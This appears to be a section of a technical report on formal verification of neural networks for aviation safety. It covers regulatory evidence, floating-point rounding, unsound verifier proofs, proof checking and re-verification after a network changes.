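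A less extreme example has a single input, the distance to an intruder, which ranges from 0 to 60,000 feet. An approximation that covers everything beyond 3,000 feet covers 95 per cent of the input range. But if 40 per cent of the situations in which the system must act occur within 3,000 feet, the approximation covers only 60 per cent of those situations and misses the most dangerous ones.

To turn volume into probability, we need a limit on how concentrated the real cases are. If they are nowhere more than K times as dense as a uniform distribution, at most 5K per cent of them fall outside the approximation. With K = 2, the approximation covers at least 90 per cent of real cases. With K = 20 or more, this bound guarantees nothing, and in the example with five inputs, K is at least 32.

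A more direct way is to check recorded cases. If 59 independent cases, drawn at random from real operation, all lie inside the approximation, we can be 95 per cent confident that it covers at least 95 per cent of such cases. Successive moments of one flight are not independent, and old recordings may not represent a new route or new air traffic. To be equally confident that fewer than one case in a million falls outside, we would need about three million cases without an exception.

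### Formal evidence in aviation guidance

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. A computed precondition can support the claim that the network meets a requirement on a stated set of inputs. Other claims need other evidence, such as operating data, sensor tests and flight tests. The proof behind the precondition must also hold for the program that runs on board, including its rounding errors.

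Aviation authorities need new kinds of evidence partly because an established test measure for conventional software, the share of code that the tests exercise, doesn't work for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can reach 100 per cent on a neural network, because every input exercises all neurons to some degree.

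The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set objectives for machine learning in a series of concept papers. One objective, LM-04, is to provide quantified limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring formal methods and run-time monitors as ways to meet such objectives. It has studied formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace in the *ForMuLA* project.

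Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets LM-04 exactly, because the developers have checked every permitted input and corrected every error. They make the same argument for LM-10 and IMP-11, which require developers to verify the trained network and its implementation against their requirements. The argument rests on the researchers' own reading of the objectives and applies only to the grid points.

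The European rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation. A September 2026 paper by EASA (2026) still presented the specifications and the latest concept paper as proposals.

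The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. It has agreed with Collins on how to demonstrate compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the network's design and intended use, its training data and process, and test results as evidence. They do not mention a formal proof. For future systems, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the intended operating conditions. A verifier could provide evidence on sensitivity.

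The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) examines run-time assurance among other methods. It concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in safety assurance and certification.

For other fields, the draft specification ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 describes methods beyond ordinary testing for analysing AI systems. It lists autonomous mobility among the areas where formal verification can help show compliance.

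SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing a joint aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The draft they presented in 2025 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation. It also excludes the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could lead to a catastrophe. A network that replaces the ACAS Xu table would therefore probably fall outside the first edition, although researchers have studied the preconditions of such networks more closely than those of almost any others.

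## Rounding errors, software faults and proof checking

Most proofs about a network treat it as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program computes with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Most verifiers also use floating-point numbers, and a verifier is a large program that may contain bugs. These problems cast doubt on one premise of the argument for a whole system, namely that every input in the precondition gives an acceptable output.

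### The order of addition

A floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits in single precision and 53 in double precision. The computer rounds the result of every operation to a number it can store. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can store only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Therefore (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

The order of addition matters too. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Suppose a neuron adds its three inputs and the postcondition requires an output of at most 0.6. In real arithmetic, the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) lies on the boundary of the precondition and satisfies it. A program that adds from left to right wrongly excludes this input, while one that adds the last two numbers first includes it.

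Developers seldom choose the order of the additions. A graphics processor adds many parts of a sum at the same time, and how it divides the sum depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. The order can also change between runs.

An exact precondition is especially prone to this problem because it includes inputs whose outputs only just satisfy the postcondition. The organisers of VNN-COMP face the same problem when they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 they required the input to meet its limits exactly and computed the output with a fixed version of one reference program. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the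 counterexample does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since no rule can settle cases at the boundary independently of the program that runs the network.

### Certified networks that misbehaved

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed images until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified that no small change could alter the network's answer. They then looked for mistakes by trying tiny random variations of the permitted change that brought the network closest to one. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had certified that this could not happen. Winograd convolution, a fast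 but less accurate algorithm, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The linear bounds of CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, were harder to exploit. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the boundary. An inner approximation from linear bounds has the same accidental protection, although splitting reduces this protection by tightening the bounds. However, Jia and Rinard did mislead CROWN with a network whose weights they had chosen for that purpose.

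Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can bound the real-number output correctly and still be wrong about the deployed program. For example, adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in that order in single precision gives 2, which is exact. If 2²⁴ is moved to the front, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order will report that the sum can only be 2, even if the deployed program uses the second order and gets 0.

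They built digit classifiers in which a sum of this kind switches between normal and harmful behaviour. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11 per cent when the processor handled one at a time. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four such networks. In one of the networks that all eight missed, the harmful behaviour never appeared in the settings the researchers tried, but some permitted order of addition would trigger it.

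Szász and colleagues also repeated an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021), which exploits rounding errors in the verifier instead of in the deployed network. Three verifiers that use optimization solvers failed to detect the hidden behaviour, while those that use only bound propagation detected it.

These results matter most to anyone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce huge weights that cancel each other, so for a developer's own network the main danger is at the boundary, as in Jia and Rinard's experiment with fixed networks.

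### False proofs

Verifiers also produce errors unrelated to rounding. These are hard to notice because a false proof looks like a true one until somebody finds a counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision-transformer problem, and the organisers only later found that the proofs were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made such mistakes detectable by training networks with hidden counterexamples. Each network must give a wrong answer at a chosen input but right answers at all the nearby inputs that a search is likely to try, and these two aims conflict. The training produced 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that strong searches failed to find. The benchmark also contains problems without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

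Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none. The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that gave wrong bounds for average pooling when neighbouring patches overlapped. Agreement between these two tools was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the fault, but the cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown. None of the tools gave a false proof for the plain ReLU networks without pooling, the kind researchers most often compute preconditions for.

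PreBoxes depends on α,β-CROWN to prove its boxes, so a false proof there would put bad inputs into the precondition.

At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of 13 tools gave at least one wrong result, counting missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 penalties, partly because of a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. SoundnessBench accounted for eight of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and for α,β-CROWN's only penalty. The version of SoundnessBench in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* was easier to interpret, because every problem had a counterexample, so a tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug.

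Another entrant, SobolBox, shows that a tool can have a good record in the competition without being sound. It searches for the smallest and largest outputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds satisfy the property. This method is unsound, according to the tool's own description. The organisers accepted 204 of its reported proofs and penalised only two of its answers.

### Outward rounding and exact arithmetic

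The usual defence against rounding errors in a verifier is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The verifier stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the earlier sum, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and adding 1 again raises the upper bound to 2²⁴ + 4. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval from 0 to 4, which contains both the exact answer 2 and the computed answer 0.

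In the other order, however, every step is exact and the interval contains only 2. Outward rounding thus covers the real-number result and the result of the verifier's own order, but it can miss the results of other orders. If the deployed program always uses one known order and precision, the verifier can follow them exactly. If the order varies, the verifier would have to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

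*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, presents JET, a solver that applies outward rounding on graphics processors. JET gives every neuron an interval and narrows the intervals forwards from the input and backwards from the output condition. It then halves the input box and repeats, testing the midpoint of each box as a possible counterexample. If JET finds no counterexample but leaves a box narrower than 10⁻⁶ unsettled, it returns "unknown".

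Tsao and Talbot compared JET with other tools on nine problems in which networks encode 3-SAT formulas. They switched off the tools' separate searches for counterexamples and allowed five minutes per problem. Any bad inputs in these problems are isolated points, so a tiny error in a bound can make a tool miss them.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
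| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems of this kind in 2026 with its competition settings, so the first two rows are a poor guide to its normal performance. The last three rows show the drawbacks of outward rounding. PyRAT spent so much time switching between rounding modes that it settled only one problem. Both of JET's answers were counterexamples, so it has not yet proved a property in these tests, and an inner approximation requires such proofs.

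A verifier can avoid rounding errors by using exact rational arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard give three reasons why this is not a complete solution. It is likely to be slow, every preliminary calculation must also be exact, and the result holds only for a network that also computes exactly. They knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic.

### A margin at the boundary

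If rounding changes an output by at most E, we can replace the postcondition y ≤ 0.5 with y ≤ 0.5 − E. Every input whose output in real arithmetic satisfies the stricter condition then has a computed output of at most 0.5. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, a margin of E = 0.001 reduces the area of the precondition by only about 0.1 per cent.

Proving a value for E is harder. In single precision, the error in adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 50 numbers between −1 and 1, this bound is at most about 0.00015. For 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, it is about 6, so the computed sum could be far from the exact value of 2. A bound for a whole network must also include the rounding of each product and carry the errors through all later layers. Such a bound does not cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which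 compute different intermediate sums.

Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, for example by verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. The verifier's error may be larger than the difference between the two bounds, and an attacker can scale the network's scores to magnify rounding errors.

Integer addition gives the same exact result in any order, as long as the sums stay within the available range. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantised networks, whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps. A quantised network computes a different function from the original, so it needs its own precondition.

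### Proofs for a small checker

A verifier can support each answer with evidence that a much simpler program checks. One input that violates a property is enough to disprove it, but a proof that the property holds must cover infinitely many inputs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds such proofs to Marabou as a tree of cases. Each branch fixes a neuron as on or off, and each leaf usually holds a list of multipliers that proves its case impossible.

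Take the two-neuron network again, and let x₁ run from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.75. To prove that y never exceeds 0.5 in this box, suppose that it does for some input. If both neurons are on, three equations hold:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, y = h₁ + h₂.

Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.4 in the box. This contradicts the assumption, so the case is impossible. The same argument rules out the other three leaves, since y is at most 0.45 if only one neuron is on and 0 if neither is.

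Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. The checker confirms that the branches cover both signs of each neuron and that the multipliers in each leaf produce a contradiction. The verifier can use any method to find the multipliers, because a wrong list fails the check.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou proved 113 of 180 properties, and its proofs contained 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves and accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full. A slower, more precise solver then showed that all 77 rejected cases were impossible, taking under 20 seconds for each, so the check had found errors in the proofs but no false conclusions.

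The checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) present a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and has a computer-checked proof of its core, including the use of Farkas' lemma. They have proved only some properties of the remaining code, and they report that the new checker is more reliable but scales less well.

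Even a perfect proof checker leaves gaps. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, so the proof does not cover that step. The experiments also ran without several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, because proof production did not yet support them. The proof still assumes real-number arithmetic, so the deployed program also needs a margin for rounding error.

With this approach, a fast tool can propose polytopes for a precondition using floating-point arithmetic, and a proof-producing verifier can then confirm each one. Verification takes more work as the number of polytopes grows, which is a reason to prefer a few large ones. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of VNN-COMP is to require a proof for every property reported as proved.

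### When the network changes

A precondition is guaranteed only for the network it was computed for. Suppose an update to the two-neuron network raises the output weight of h₁ from 1 to 1.1. The input (0.5, 0) used to give 0.5, which satisfied y ≤ 0.5, but now gives 0.55, so the old precondition contains an input that violates the bound. Retraining can also change any of the weights, as can quantisation, which rounds them to fewer digits. A new processor or software library does not change the weights but can change the rounding, so the margin needs checking again.

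Every precondition also needs a new proof after a deliberate repair, because the repair may change the network's behaviour outside the region it was meant to correct. Sotoudeh and Thakur changed a few weights of an aircraft collision-avoidance network to correct its advisories on a chosen two-dimensional slice. They could divide the slice into regions where the network is affine, so they only had to check finitely many points to control its behaviour on the whole slice. Some repairs also improved the advisories on other slices, but the method did not guarantee this.

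Changes in preprocessing are easier to handle. Suppose a network receives a distance divided by 60,000 feet, and its precondition requires this input to be at least 0.05, which means at least 3,000 feet. If a new version divides by 80,000 instead, the condition on the network's input remains correct but now means at least 4,000 feet, so a monitor that still uses the 3,000-foot limit wrongly accepts 3,500 feet. If the preprocessing is affine, substituting its new formula into the inequalities gives the new precondition without reanalyzing the network.

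Other parts of the old work can also be reused:

- If only the first layers change, the sets that the backward procedure computed for the later layers remain valid. If only the output layer changes, the network keeps its activation patterns and their polytopes.
- If the old and new outputs differ by at most δ, an inner approximation computed with a margin of δ remains valid. In the example, the outputs differ by 0.1h₁, which is at most 0.1, so every input that was proved to satisfy y ≤ 0.4 still satisfies y ≤ 0.5. A verifier can prove such a limit by treating the two networks as one.
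- Old polytopes can serve as candidates for a verifier, which is usually easier than searching for new ones.
- Old proofs may still work. With the new weight, the multipliers from the earlier leaf give y = 0.1h₁ + 2x₁ − 1. Since h₁ is at most 0.45 in the box, y is at most 0.445 and the contradiction remains. The other leaves also pass, so the box stays proved even though the full precondition has changed.

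The last two methods are most likely to succeed after small changes. After full retraining, few of the old polytopes may remain valid. The postcondition can stay the same, and so can any proof that outputs satisfying it keep the modelled system safe, because neither depends on the network's weights.
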